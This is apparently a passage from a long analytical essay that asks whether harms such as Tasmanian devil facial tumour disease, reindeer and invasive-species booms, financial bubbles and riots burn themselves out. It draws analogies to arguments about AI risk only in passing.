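Even a disease with a threshold can wipe out a small population, because chance alone may kill every animal. Suppose an outbreak kills each animal with a probability of one half, independently of the others. It would wipe out a group of five about once in 32 outbreaks, but a group of 100 only about once in 10^30. If only a few animals survive, they may also fail to find mates. One extinction on Patton and colleagues' list is that of a Polynesian tree snail, *Partula turgida*, which was killed off by a microscopic parasite when it survived only in captivity. Once something else has made a species rare, it may die out from a disease that it could easily have withstood when it was common.

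### The Tasmanian devil

The Tasmanian devil, the largest surviving marsupial carnivore, has had a contagious cancer since the 1980s. When one devil bites another, living tumour cells can pass between them and grow into large tumours on the face and in the mouth. The disease kills nearly every devil that catches it, usually within about six months.

In *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*, Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues (2023) compared the DNA of 78 of these tumours and estimated that the cancer arose around 1986, in a single female. Her cells have outlived her by decades. The cancer can survive the death of any one host, but it still needs a supply of living devils.

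People or the devils' immune systems might have stopped the disease early, but neither did. People first recorded it in 1996, about ten years after it began, when they photographed devils with facial tumours in north-east Tasmania. The devils' immune systems didn't reject the foreign cells because the tumour cells largely stop making the surface molecules that immune systems usually use to recognise another animal's cells.

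#### The forecast of extinction

The tumour seemed to infect only devils, so it had no obvious reservoir in other species. If its spread depended on density, it should have faded before the devils died out. McCallum and Jones warned in 2006 that it might not fade, because devils bite each other mainly around mating. Males guard females and fight over them even where devils are scarce.

By 2009 ecologists had trapped, marked and released devils at six sites, and their results fitted the warning. More than half of the two- and three-year-olds had the disease, even at a site where it had reduced the density of devils by up to 90 percent over twelve years. If the spread of the disease depended on density, infection there should have been falling. The ecologists concluded that the tumour could drive the devil extinct and urged conservationists to keep a disease-free insurance population.

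Cunningham, Comte and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying 25 years of disease-caused declines in Tasmanian devil populations*, combined 35 years of night-time roadside counts with trapping records. They estimate that the population fell from 53,000 devils in 1996 to 16,900 in 2020, and that local densities fell by 82 percent. Storfer and colleagues' 2025 review gives a similar average decline of 77 percent at nine infected sites.

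But the decline has slowed, and devils still live throughout their range, including in places where early models predicted they would be gone by now. Australian Geographic (2026) gives a current estimate of 15,000 devils and a forecast that the population will level off at about 12,000 in 2030. Most of the remaining losses are in the west, where the tumour arrived recently. If the forecast is right, the species will have lost about 77 percent of its 1996 numbers without going extinct.

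#### What slowed the decline

Density does seem to have affected how the tumour spread between populations. Cunningham and colleagues found that it moved across Tasmania quickly where devils were common and more slowly where they were scarce. Contact at mating may therefore keep the disease going within a population, while low density slows its spread to the next one. *Disruption of Metapopulation Structure Reduces Tasmanian Devil Facial Tumour Disease Spread* (2021) also treats both kinds of spread as likely, but its model includes only density-dependent spread. In that model, the number of cases falls soon after the devils start to decline and rises again when they recover, whereas infection in the field has stayed high.

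The tumour also kills slowly enough that devils have time to breed. It has a long latent period, the time between infection and visible illness, so an infected female can often breed in the next mating season. Devils have also started breeding younger. McCallum and Jones reported a threefold increase in females that bred in their first year.

Behaviour may help too. Devils with large tumours interact less with other devils, and after a population declines, females range over smaller areas that overlap less. Both changes reduce the chance of an infectious bite, although the devils don't intend this.

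The devils have probably evolved as well. In *Rapid evolutionary response to a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils*, Epstein, Jones and colleagues (2016) compared DNA from 294 devils at three sites. Some were sampled before the tumour arrived or during its first year there, and others later. Two regions of the genome had changed unusually fast at all three sites, within about four to six generations (roughly eight to twelve years). Five of the seven genes in those regions are linked to cancer or immunity in other mammals.

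That link alone is not very strong evidence, because a quarter of randomly chosen pairs of regions also contained a gene of a relevant type. The fact that the same two regions changed at three separate sites is stronger evidence. Some wild devils have also recovered from tumours, and comparing their DNA with that of other infected devils points to genes involved in immunity and cancer risk. A single mutation in the tumours that switches on a growth-suppressing gene also seems to contribute to recovery, so the cancer may be changing too.

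Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population escapes extinction by adapting. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* (2026) reviews models in which this happens at intermediate levels of danger. The disease has to kill enough animals to favour resistant ones, but not so many that the population disappears first. If transmission and mortality are too high, either the host or the parasite dies out. The Tasmanian devils were lucky that some of them already carried useful genetic variants, because a few generations leave little time for new ones to arise. These variants spread because animals without them die, so evolutionary rescue may save the species without helping most of the devils that catch the tumour.

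#### Is the epidemic settling down?

Patton and colleagues tried to measure the change in the epidemic directly by estimating the effective reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case leads to at a given time. Cases increase when this number is above 1 and decrease when it is below 1. The researchers reconstructed the cancer's family tree from mutations in 51 tumours, because a fast-spreading disease branches quickly. Their estimate peaked at about 3.5 shortly after the disease was discovered and then fell to about 1.

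Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024), in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*, rejected the result from Patton's team. They argued that most of the mutations behind it were probably errors, because the team hadn't read the tumours' DNA enough times to detect mutations reliably. The team's data for a typical tumour missed 47 percent of the 1,311 mutations that all of these tumours should share. The team's mutation rate was also about 1,300 times the rate Stammnitz and colleagues found in their own data, and closer to that of some viruses than to that of a typical mammalian cancer.

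They also objected to the choice of tumours. Both research groups had picked tumours to cover as much variety as possible, and such a sample can make the family tree branch in ways that don't reflect how fast the disease spread.

Patton's group replied in *Response to “No evidence that transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence”* (2025). It conceded that it had filtered the data poorly, but reported that the reproduction number still fell towards 1 in both a corrected analysis and the critics' own data. This largely answers the objection about errors. It answers the objection about sampling less well, because the critics had applied that objection to both sets of data.

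Even a reliable estimate that the tumour's reproduction number is about 1 wouldn't show that the devils were safe. Suppose half the devils always have the tumour, the population shrinks by 10 percent a year, and each case lasts about a year. The number of cases then also shrinks by 10 percent a year, which gives a reproduction number of about 0.9. Given realistic uncertainty in the estimate, researchers could hardly distinguish this slow decline of both devils and tumour from stable coexistence. Counts of living devils are therefore better evidence of their prospects than the reproduction number is.

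Simulations suggest that the devils will probably survive. A 2019 study simulated individual devils and the growth of their tumours, and kept the versions of the model that matched ten years of field data. Over the 100 years after the tumour arrived, the tumour died out in 57 percent of these versions, devils and tumour coexisted in 22 percent, and the devils died out in 21 percent. A 2024 model also allowed devils and tumours to evolve. Devils survived in 77 percent of its simulations, and in 50 percent they coexisted with the tumour.

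Storfer and colleagues' review presents this as a rise in the devils' chance of survival from 57 to 77 percent. But the 57 percent counts only cases where the tumour disappeared. Including cases where devils and tumour coexist raises the earlier figure to 79 percent. Both models therefore give the devils a little over a one in five chance of extinction, and they differ mainly in how likely the tumour is to persist. Where the two coexist, the models predict a devil population about 50 to 60 percent of its former size.

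#### A cancer that did not end

Dogs may have reached a lasting coexistence with a contagious cancer, the canine transmissible venereal tumour. It spreads mainly during mating, and all its cells descend from one animal that died thousands of years ago. Epstein and colleagues estimated that the tumour is at least 11,000 years old, though some later estimates are lower. It is generally not fatal, perhaps because dogs and the tumour have adapted to each other.

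The dog tumour fits the ordering premise much better than ordinary human cancers do, since most dogs survive it. But it fits the frequency premise worse, because it has never died out. A contagious cancer that leaves its hosts alive won't end for lack of hosts. Nobody knows how many dogs it killed before it became mild, or whether it was ever as deadly as the devils' tumour.

The devils may not have thousands of years without another new disease. In 2014 biologists found a second contagious cancer, DFT2, which arose in a male devil around 2011, about 25 years after the first, DFT1. *Tracing the rise of malignant cell lines* (2019) reported 23 devils with DFT2, all on the d'Entrecasteaux peninsula in the south-east. DFT2 has since begun to spread slowly north.

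DFT2 accumulates single-letter mutations about three times as fast as DFT1, and in laboratory cultures it grows twice as fast. Storfer and colleagues report that when researchers grew the two together, DFT2 always outcompeted DFT1, even when it started with only 30 percent of the cells. These results don't show that it will do the same in wild devils. DFT2 cells usually carry the surface markers that DFT1 cells suppress, so they must escape the immune system in some other way. Resistance to DFT1 may therefore not protect against DFT2. A population that has lost more than two thirds of its animals to one cancer is also less able to survive a second.

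#### Help for the devils, and harm to their neighbours

Conservationists eventually bred healthy devils in zoos and wildlife parks, and later released some on Maria Island, off the Tasmanian coast, where the tumour had never been. If the wild population on the main island died out, these animals could in principle replace it.

Releasing them there before that happens could do harm. Storfer and colleagues warn that devils from tumour-free areas could dilute the resistance that local devils have evolved, and that a denser population could give the disease more hosts. Captive breeding and releases are also expensive, and may add little to the wild population. A vaccine would be better, but nobody knows whether one is possible. The review concludes that the devils may not need any intervention against DFT1, but it does not settle how dangerous DFT2 is.

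The tumour has also affected animals that it can't infect. With fewer devils around, feral cats have become more common, and southern brown bandicoots, small marsupials that the cats hunt, have declined. Spotted-tailed quolls, smaller relatives of the devil, now look for food at different hours. Where devils have been scarce for at least ten quoll generations, quoll populations also exchange fewer genes with one another. These effects could outlast the epidemic. If cats wiped out a bandicoot population, the devils' recovery would not be enough to bring it back.

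## Population booms: crashes that come late or not at all

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 young reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, where it ran a radio navigation station. The station soon closed and the people left. The reindeer had thick mats of lichen to eat and no predator larger than an arctic fox. They became the textbook example of a population that overshoots its limits.

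### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

The biologist David Klein visited the island in 1957, 1963 and 1966, and reported these numbers in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968):

| Year | Reindeer | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | Animals released: 24 females and 5 males |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 1,226 counted on foot, plus about 10 percent for animals missed |
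| 1963 | 6,000 | A survey of the whole island from two helicopters |
| 1966 | 42 | A count on foot, checked from the air |

Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, disagree with Klein about why the herd crashed, but they use the same counts. Up to 1963 the herd grew by about 32 percent a year, doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, the herd could reach four times its ceiling if the limit took effect five years late.

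Nobody saw the crash happen, and the first sign of it was missed. In May 1964 people on a Navy plane flying over the island saw no reindeer, but Klein and his colleagues assumed the plane had flown too high and too fast to spot them. Fifteen months later, Coast Guard men went ashore to hunt and found bleached skeletons. Klein worked out from the bones that almost the whole herd had starved in the late winter of 1963–64. All but one of the 42 survivors were female, and there were no calves. His team shot ten of the survivors as specimens. By the 1980s the island had no reindeer.

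Klein thought the herd had helped cause its own collapse. By 1963 lichen had almost disappeared from its winter diet, and adult females weighed 38 percent less on average than in 1957. The winter that followed was one of the snowiest on record in the region.

Miller and colleagues think the snow alone would have been enough to cause the crash on St Matthew. Klein had reported that the number of calves per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but Miller's team found that the first figure came from an unrepresentative sample and should also have been about 60. The reindeer had lost weight, but only down to about the weight of mainland reindeer. Hard winters on Canada's Arctic islands have killed 68 to 83 percent of the caribou in a single year, even with only about one animal per 25 to 35 square kilometres, compared with 18 reindeer per square kilometre on St Matthew.

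The caribou show that a herd can crash without being crowded. But Miller and colleagues know of no other herd that lost 99 percent of its animals in one winter, as the St Matthew herd did, so the caribou don't show that a well-fed herd there would have lost as many. If hunger made the difference, the herd limited itself, but if the snow alone killed it, the crash is poor evidence that booms end themselves. Miller and colleagues accept that the shortage of lichen would eventually have checked the herd, but they expect that this would have taken years.

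Whichever explanation is right, the reindeer had already eaten most of the lichen. *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming* (Klein and Shulski, 2009) compares St Matthew with neighbouring Hall Island, which the reindeer never reached. In 1985 St Matthew had 6 percent as much lichen as similar ground on Hall Island. By 2005, 41 years after the crash, it had 12 percent. The slow recovery was partly due to a warmer, drier climate with less fog.

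Lichen has also been slow to return on Hagemeister Island, in south-western Alaska, which has had no reindeer since 1993. *Monitoring recovery of overgrazed lichen communities on Hagemeister Island, southwestern Alaska* estimates that there will be enough lichen to graze after 34 to 41 years, but that full recovery will take 71 to 400 years. The St George Island model assumes that lichen never grows back, which would have been nearly right on St Matthew for at least four decades.

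### How often invaders crash

St Matthew is only one island, and people remember it because the crash was so extreme. Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, looked for other introduced species whose numbers had fallen by at least 90 percent in less than 30 years. They called spontaneous crashes "a minor phenomenon". Only a few species, among them the giant African snail and Canadian pondweed, seemed to expand rapidly and then decline rapidly in place after place.

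A 2016 analysis of exotic birds found a much higher rate of collapse. Of 44 established populations that had declined at some point, 16 (36 percent) had collapsed, meaning that they fell by at least 90 percent within ten years and then stayed down for at least three years. The analysis used Christmas Bird Counts from Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami. In these counts, volunteers record all the birds they can find within a fixed circle on one day each year.

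That percentage depends heavily on which populations are in the sample. The ecologists started with 68 and left out those that hadn't declined. The 16 collapses are 24 percent of all 68. They also include some birds that were never common. The yellow-faced grassquit in Hawaii peaked at one bird for every 17 hours of searching, so it probably did little harm before it collapsed. But the common myna, which peaked at 135 birds an hour, also collapsed.

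Most of the 44 populations lived on islands. Strayer and colleagues suspect that islands and lakes are especially prone to booms and busts, because food runs out sooner there and a crowded population has nowhere to go. If so, the 36 percent figure may be too high for invaders on continents. Four of the six populations in Puerto Rico collapsed and none of those in Los Angeles did, but the analysis found no clear effect of location overall.

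It is unclear whether these birds collapsed because they were newcomers, since three of 12 declining native bird populations in Hawaii had also collapsed by the same standard.

Invasive ants seem to offer stronger evidence that population booms can burn out, but they don't show how often this happens. Ecologists have seen collapses or substantial declines in nearly all the major invasive species, including the Argentine ant and the yellow crazy ant. However, a species is counted even if only some of its populations have declined and others are thriving.

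The definition of a crash can matter even more than the choice of species. In *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, Oro and Tirabassi (2026) studied 47 species of waterbirds over 40 years as they returned to 53 Spanish wetlands that had gained legal protection. There were enough birds to analyse trends in 102 populations. Of these, 77 percent went through a boom and bust by a loose definition, which required only that average numbers rise to a peak and then fall. Only 13 of the 102 met a stricter definition, which required a sustained peak of more than 50 breeding pairs, a low point of fewer than 10, and a final level less than half the peak.

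These were native birds returning to old habitat, so they are only indirect evidence about invaders. But they suggest that a species can boom and bust even when it colonises a place where it is native.

Many more of the waterbird populations never became large and lasted 4.3 years on average. Counting them would make it look as if most invasions burn out, but these populations disappeared before they were big enough to cause trouble. Someone deciding what to do about an invader that is already abundant needs to know how other abundant invaders fared.

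Many introduced species that boomed have not crashed. *Range size and abundance dynamics of Japanese breeding birds over 40 years* (2025) reports that Japan's non-native birds generally became more widespread and more numerous over that time, with two exceptions. The red-billed leiothrix more than tripled its range in 20 years. *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability* (2024) reports that a predatory water flea has stayed abundant in the eastern Gulf of Finland since the late 1990s. Local managers surveyed for *Management Measures and Trends of Biological Invasions in Europe* (2025) reported that the number of invasive species, the area they occupy and their effects on wildlife were all still increasing. These are managers' impressions, though, and new arrivals could raise all three totals even if some older invaders were declining.

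### Crashes that never happened

Some reported crashes may be measurement errors. Researchers usually measure a crash by how far numbers fell after the highest count on record. But counts of wild animals vary a great deal from year to year, and the highest is likely to come from a year when the count was too high.

Suppose an invasive species has a constant population of 1,000, and yearly counts scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 300. Among 30 counts, the highest will typically be about 1,600 and the lowest about 400. If the lowest comes after the highest, the population will seem to have fallen by 75 percent, although it hasn't changed.

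Strayer and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations, including some that grew to a steady level. It often detected busts in these steady populations, and it exaggerated the busts that were real. The errors were worst when the counts were noisy and the records short. Averaging the counts over several years helped, but the method was accurate only under the most favourable conditions.

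A method that looks for lasting shifts in the average worked better. It produced few false alarms in the steady populations, but when a simulated population began to fall in year 10, it typically didn't detect the change until year 14 or 15. A manager using it would wait four or five years to learn that the invader had started to decline.

This bias probably doesn't explain the high rates among exotic birds and Spanish waterbirds. The exotic bird analysis allowed for counting errors and put the probability of a collapse above 90 percent for 15 of the 16 populations. Oro and Tirabassi used the slower method, which looks for lasting shifts. Much of the older literature is less reliable. Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on booms and busts among introduced species, and 23 of them supported the claim with a narrative instead of a numerical test. Eleven papers relied on records of five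 years or less.

### What can follow a crash, or cause it

A crash may be one low point in a cycle. Reindeer on St Paul Island, another island in the Bering Sea, peaked in 1938 and had nearly died out by 1950. They then recovered for 12 years before about 40 percent of the herd was lost in a single winter. Of the 16 exotic bird populations that collapsed, four later rose back above the threshold for a collapse. Simberloff and Gibbons suspect that several of the best-known crashes of introduced species were also temporary lows, although a population on a small island may die out before it recovers.

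A population can stay small for years and still end in an outbreak. In September 2009, students on a class trip to Lake Mendota in Wisconsin pulled up a net containing hundreds of spiny water fleas, an invasive species that nobody had recorded there. By then the lake held billions. Spear, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations*, used remains in the lake's sediment to show that the species had been there for at least a decade, undetected in as many as 200 rounds of sampling. An unusually cold summer then set off the outbreak. Survivors of a population crash could be just as hard to find, although these water fleas weren't survivors of one.

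Other crashes happened because people deliberately controlled the invader. In the papers that Strayer and colleagues reviewed, this was the explanation for a bust that authors most often supported with evidence. Some forms of control, such as harvesting, keep an invader's numbers down only while they continue. Others fail altogether, as 15 years of netting lake trout in Yellowstone Lake did. Counting a successful campaign as a natural crash makes intervention look unnecessary when it actually caused the decline.

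An invader can also decline because a second one displaces it, as the quagga mussel did to the zebra mussel in the Great Lakes. This may happen often because, as Strayer and colleagues point out, the species that spread fastest tend to arrive first but may be weaker competitors than those that follow. In Iceland, the introduced Nootka lupine enriches the soil with nitrogen, and cow parsley, another introduced plant that needs rich soil, may then replace it. In that case the lupine has caused its own decline, but native plants may be no better off.

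Sometimes an invasive species' numbers don't fall even after its enemies start killing more of it. Zebra mussels had few effective predators when they reached the Hudson River. Over the next 20 years, their annual death rate rose from 46 percent to more than 99 percent, partly because blue crabs learned to eat them. Yet there were as many mussels as before, because enough young ones settled each year to replace those that died.

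The crabs still helped. The mussels now died younger and smaller, and the tiny animals that had declined since the mussels arrived began to recover. Strayer and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of mussels and their effect on those animals. A provoked response can therefore reduce the harm an invader does without reducing its numbers, and the harm can also persist after the numbers fall.

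### The argument for doing nothing

If invasions usually fade, it may be best to leave them alone. Strayer and colleagues attribute versions of this view to a 2011 article in The Economist and to two popular books, Ken Thompson's *Where Do Camels Belong?* (2014) and Fred Pearce's *The New Wild* (2015). Pearce writes that most introduced species either die out quickly or "settle down and become model eco-citizens". The idea probably has wider appeal, since an overwhelming majority in a Dutch survey thought nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion.

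This is the closest precedent for the burnout argument about AI.

The best argument for waiting is that intervention can be expensive and do harm of its own. In the nineteenth century, New Zealanders released stoats to control introduced rabbits. The stoats failed to control the rabbits, but they helped drive several native bird species into decline or extinction. Those birds might have been better off if people had done nothing about the rabbits.

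Two ecologists who reviewed the declines of invasive ants argued that pesticides might even prolong an invasion by preventing a collapse that would otherwise have happened. They didn't recommend ignoring the ants, though. Many invasive ants compete poorly when scarce, so a decline may lead to further decline, and the ecologists wanted managers to learn how to encourage this.

Waiting has sometimes worked. ECO Magazine's *Invasive Crayfish Sabotages its Own Success, Study Says* describes research on rusty crayfish in 17 Wisconsin lakes between 1972 and 2017. Crayfish numbers fell in about half the lakes, probably because the crayfish had destroyed the water plants that sheltered them from fish. Eric Larson, the ecologist who led the research, thinks it is worth finding out whether managers could wait out some invasions. Water plants can recover when the crayfish decline, but in one case this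 took 33 years.

Simberloff and Gibbons reject waiting for invaders to collapse as a general policy, but make an exception for the few species that have repeatedly collapsed by themselves. Strayer and colleagues call it "particularly unwise" to do nothing on the assumption that a harmful invader will soon go away, though they accept that doing nothing may sometimes be right.

Their main objection is that managers can seldom predict a crash, because they would need to know what is driving the population. Researchers often don't know this even after a crash. Of the 56 papers that Strayer and colleagues reviewed, only 16 demonstrated the cause of the bust, and most of the others offered a hypothesis.

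Waiting for a crash that never comes can also be a worse mistake than fighting an invader that would have crashed anyway. Needless control wastes money, but a manager who waits may lose the chance to get rid of the invader, because eradication works best while a population is small. A crash is a good time to act for the same reason, and a manager who took it as proof that the problem was over would miss the opportunity. The ecologists who analysed the exotic birds suggest that even a temporary collapse could make it possible to eradicate a species that was previously too numerous.

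Intervening can do more harm than waiting if the remedy is as dangerous as the stoats were. That is a reason to choose remedies carefully, but it doesn't make a population crash more likely.

Better crash statistics wouldn't settle the debate, because they bear mainly on how often populations crash. Even if nine in ten invasive populations eventually crashed, waiting would be a bad policy if most of them did permanent damage first.

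### Damage that outlasts the boom

When African jewelfish boomed in the Florida Everglades, two native fish species declined by more than 70 percent and four others by 50 to 62 percent. After the jewelfish crashed, some of the native species returned to their earlier numbers but others did not, and the mix of species was still different at least four years later.

Other invaders have not burned out even after thousands of years. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2025) describes how Austronesian voyagers carried the Pacific rat to remote islands thousands of years ago. The rats still live on some of those islands, whose ecosystems they have permanently altered.

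The brown tree snake did some of the best-documented permanent damage. It reached the Pacific island of Guam shortly after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Guam's forest birds had evolved without such a predator. By the end of the century, 12 of the island's 25 resident bird species had probably stopped breeding on the main island, and the snakes had severely affected 17 of the 18 native species. In roadside surveys in northern Guam, species that lost at least 90 percent of their numbers took about nine years on average to do so. Waiting ten years to see whether the snake population would crash would therefore have been too long to prevent many of these declines.

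The snakes eventually declined, from roughly 100 per hectare in parts of northern Guam in the mid-1980s to about half that or less in later estimates. They had eaten most of the birds, which reduced their own numbers, but they survived because they could still eat lizards. A predator with other food can keep hunting a rare species until none are left, much as a disease with other hosts can keep infecting a rare one.

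The Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, is extinct. The Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher survived only because people caught some of the last wild birds in the 1980s and bred them in captivity. Both have since been released on other islands, but the snakes still live in the forests on Guam where the birds used to live.

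## Bubbles and riots: what ends them and what the ending costs

Knowing that a speculative bubble will end is not much comfort, because it does much of its damage when it ends, whereas reindeer and tree snakes did theirs while they were multiplying. While prices rise, owners feel richer and few people have reason to complain. When prices fall, some owners lose their savings, others can't repay their loans, and firms that relied on their spending lay off workers.

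### Why a bubble runs out

The fundamental value of an asset is what it would be worth to someone who kept it for its income, such as rent or dividends. In a bubble, the price rises well above that value because buyers expect to resell the asset for more.

Not all economists find the idea of a bubble useful. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) quotes the definition given by Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate who doubts that bubbles exist: an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". If a rise counts as a bubble only when a fall follows, every bubble bursts by definition.

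A bubble needs new money because investors can take their profits only by selling to someone else. Suppose a company's shares are worth $1 billion, and each year a tenth of them pass from people leaving the market to newcomers. The newcomers need $100 million. If the price doubles every year, they need $3.2 billion after five years and over $100 billion after ten. They can pay with savings or borrowed money, but neither can double every year for long.

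When too little new money comes in to keep the price rising, people who bought the shares only because it was rising have a reason to sell. The price therefore can't level off at its ceiling as a population might.

Credit can postpone this moment. Lenders often accept the asset as security, so a higher price lets its owners borrow more and buy more. This raises the price a bubble can reach for a while, but it also means the price can fall further. The reindeer of St George Island, by contrast, reduced the number of animals the island could support by eating the lichen.

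### Why traders who recognise a bubble may ride it

Some traders recognise a bubble long before it bursts, and they could end it if enough of them sold. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why they may wait.

In this model, the price of an asset grows at a rate g, higher than the return r on a safe investment. Good news justifies this growth at first. At some unknown moment the growth stops being justified, but enthusiastic buyers keep the price rising. Better-informed traders then notice one after another that the asset is overpriced, and none knows whether she is among the first or the last. The enthusiasts have enough money to absorb sales by some of the informed traders. Once too many have sold, the price drops to the asset's fundamental value.

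A trader who sells early misses further gains, and one who sells late loses them all. She does best to sell once

h > (g − r)/b

Here h is her estimate of the chance per unit of time that the bubble bursts, and b is the share of the price that a crash would wipe out. Suppose the price grows by 20 percent a year, a safe investment pays 5 percent, and a crash would wipe out 30 percent of the price. Staying for another month earns her 1.25 percent more than the safe investment would. That is worth the risk as long as she thinks the chance of a crash that month is below about 4 percent.

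The delay this causes can be long. Suppose it takes two years for enough traders to notice the bubble, and each considers every possible place in the queue equally likely. At the same growth rates, each trader sells about four and a half months after noticing. The bubble bursts after 2.4 years, when the price is 43 percent above its fundamental value. If it takes four years for enough traders to notice, each waits a little over two years before selling. The bubble then lasts 6.1 years and the price reaches two and a half times the fundamental value. (The rates are invented, but the results follow from the model.)

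These traders know about the problem but respond late because they profit by waiting, unlike the engineers in the earlier example, who responded late because their figures were ten days old. Better information would help only if it reached all the traders at about the same time.

Abreu and Brunnermeier mention Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed a fund for George Soros and held internet stocks that he knew were overvalued. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. Another large fund, Tiger, closed because its manager had refused to buy such stocks and its returns couldn't keep up with those of funds that held them.

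The model also suggests why crashes are hard to predict. Minor news can set one off if it gives traders a common signal to sell. But the model assumes that every bubble bursts by some final date, even if no informed trader sells, so it can't show that bubbles must end. It only shows when informed traders will end one sooner. If they notice the bubble at sufficiently different times, they don't end it early, and it grows to its maximum size.

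### How often a doubling leads to a crash

To find out how often booms end in crashes, researchers have to choose the booms without looking at how they ended. Greenwood and colleagues did this by grouping US shares into 48 industries and looking for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's shares returned at least 100 percent within two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. They also required a return of at least 50 percent over five years, to exclude industries that were merely recovering from a slump.

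In 21 of these 40 cases (53 percent), the shares crashed, which the study defined as falling by at least 40 percent at some point in the next two years. The comparable figure for a randomly chosen two-year period is 14 percent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017).

Steeper rises were more likely to end in a crash. The chance was 20 percent for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percent, and 80 percent for those that had beaten it by 150 percent. Most of the crashes were abrupt. Greenwood and colleagues report in a 2017 working-paper version of the study that 17 of the 21 included a single month with a loss of 20 percent or more.

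The other 19 industries didn't crash within two years. Health stocks more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65 percent a year for three more years. Presumably some of these rises were justified. When a crash did come, prices first rose another 30 percent over six months, on average, so an investor who recognised the boom and sold at once would have seemed wrong for about half a year.

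The 53 percent figure is less precise than it looks because the 40 cases include far fewer than 40 independent booms. Four were parts of the late-1990s technology boom, and several others belonged to the boom of the 1920s. The two-year limit also excludes booms that crashed in the third year and those that faded slowly. Still, the study supports a modest version of the frequency premise for markets. A crash is much more likely than usual after a very steep rise, but nobody can rely on it coming soon.

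### Why credit makes the ending worse

A fall in share prices doesn't destroy factories. Shareholders who bought with their own savings become poorer and may spend less, but they can wait for prices to recover.

Debt can spread the harm to people who had nothing to do with the bubble. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $10 of her own money and $90 from a bank. If the price falls by 20 percent, the shares are worth $80 and she still owes $90. The bank may force her to sell, and if she can't make up the difference, it loses $10. Forced sales also push the price down further, which gets other borrowers into trouble. A bank with many such loans may run out of capital and stop lending, even to a bakery that never bought a share.

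The historical record fits this account. In *When Credit Bites Back* (2011), Jordà, Schularick and Taylor studied more than 200 recessions in 14 advanced countries between 1870 and 2008. Economies lost more output in recessions that came with a financial crisis than in ordinary ones. In both kinds, recessions tended to be deeper and recoveries slower when the economy had relied more on credit during the preceding expansion.

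The same economists later studied asset price bubbles and concluded that "not all bubbles are created equal" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, 2015). They found that bubbles fuelled by credit growth were much more dangerous to the financial sector and the wider economy, and that the damage when they burst was "significant and long-lasting".

These comparisons are historical, not experimental, so they can't rule out that lenders were most generous in economies that were heading for trouble anyway. Still, the pattern appears in many countries over more than a century, and its mechanism is well understood.

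Whether the ordering premise holds depends, again, on who suffers the harm. The economies in these studies eventually recovered in the sense that they grew again, but a worker who loses a job at 55 may never find another, and the output a country fails to produce during a slow recovery is lost for good. Bubbles have also tended to do the most harm when they were financed in the way that let them grow largest.

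### Rescues

Governments and central banks can contain much of the damage from a burst bubble. If a central bank lends to banks that are short of money, they don't have to sell their assets all at once or refuse a bakery a loan. The mild aftermath of the technology bubble that burst in 2000 seemed to support the view that central banks could always manage the consequences of a bubble. Jordà and his co-authors consider the 2008 crisis a severe blow to that view.

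A rescue can also restart a bubble. Bubbles end when new money runs out, and a rescue supplies more, much as a company might add to a faulty AI system's computing budget. Investors who expect a rescue may take greater risks beforehand.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's condition for selling suggests how large this second effect could be. In the earlier example, enough traders notice the bubble within two years, and it bursts once a crash would erase 30 percent of the price. If all of them are sure the government will cover half their losses, they can tolerate a crash twice as large, so they hold on until it would erase 60 percent. The bubble then lasts 6.1 years instead of 2.4. When it bursts, the traders lose 30 percent, as they would have without the rescue, and the government pays for the other 30 percent.

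In a real rescue, a government can instead protect depositors and keep banks lending while letting speculators lose their money, which gives speculators less reason to take extra risks. This is difficult in a crisis fuelled by credit, because the speculators' losses are also the banks' losses, and officials may have only a weekend to separate them.

The case for rescue is strongest after a credit boom. Letting banks fail in order to discourage the next bubble means accepting a deep recession now for a benefit that may never come. A bubble funded mostly by savings leaves less damage to contain, so a rescue helps less and may still encourage the next boom.

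An economy's recovery after a government rescue is weak evidence that planless harms burn themselves out. The long-run data include recessions in which governments intervened, and we can't tell from them how much worse those recessions would have been without intervention.

### Riots as epidemics

Riots are much shorter than most bubbles. *The dynamics of riot growth* (Burbeck, Raine and Stark, 1978) proposed that riots spread like diseases, because people who see others rioting may join in. The researchers applied the mathematics of epidemics to the riots in Los Angeles in 1965, Detroit in 1967 and Washington in 1968, which each lasted about a week or less. They found "remarkably coherent patterns" in how the number of incidents rose and fell.

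The most detailed study of this kind is of the 2005 riots in France. On 27 October, two youths died in an electricity substation outside Paris while trying to escape a police patrol. Riots spread from their suburb to more than 800 municipalities and lasted about three weeks, though the rioters stayed in their own neighbourhoods. They had no leaders and made no political demands.

Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemiological modelling of the 2005 French riots*, used daily police reports to model the spread. For a single town, with different letters, their equations are

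dA/dt = A(βP − ω)

dP/dt = −βPA

A is the number of riot incidents per day. P is the pool of potential rioters, measured by the incidents they would add. The constant β measures how readily they join, and ω is the rate at which rioters give up. The first equation has the same form as the equation for a disease whose spread depends on density, so a riot shrinks once too few potential rioters remain.

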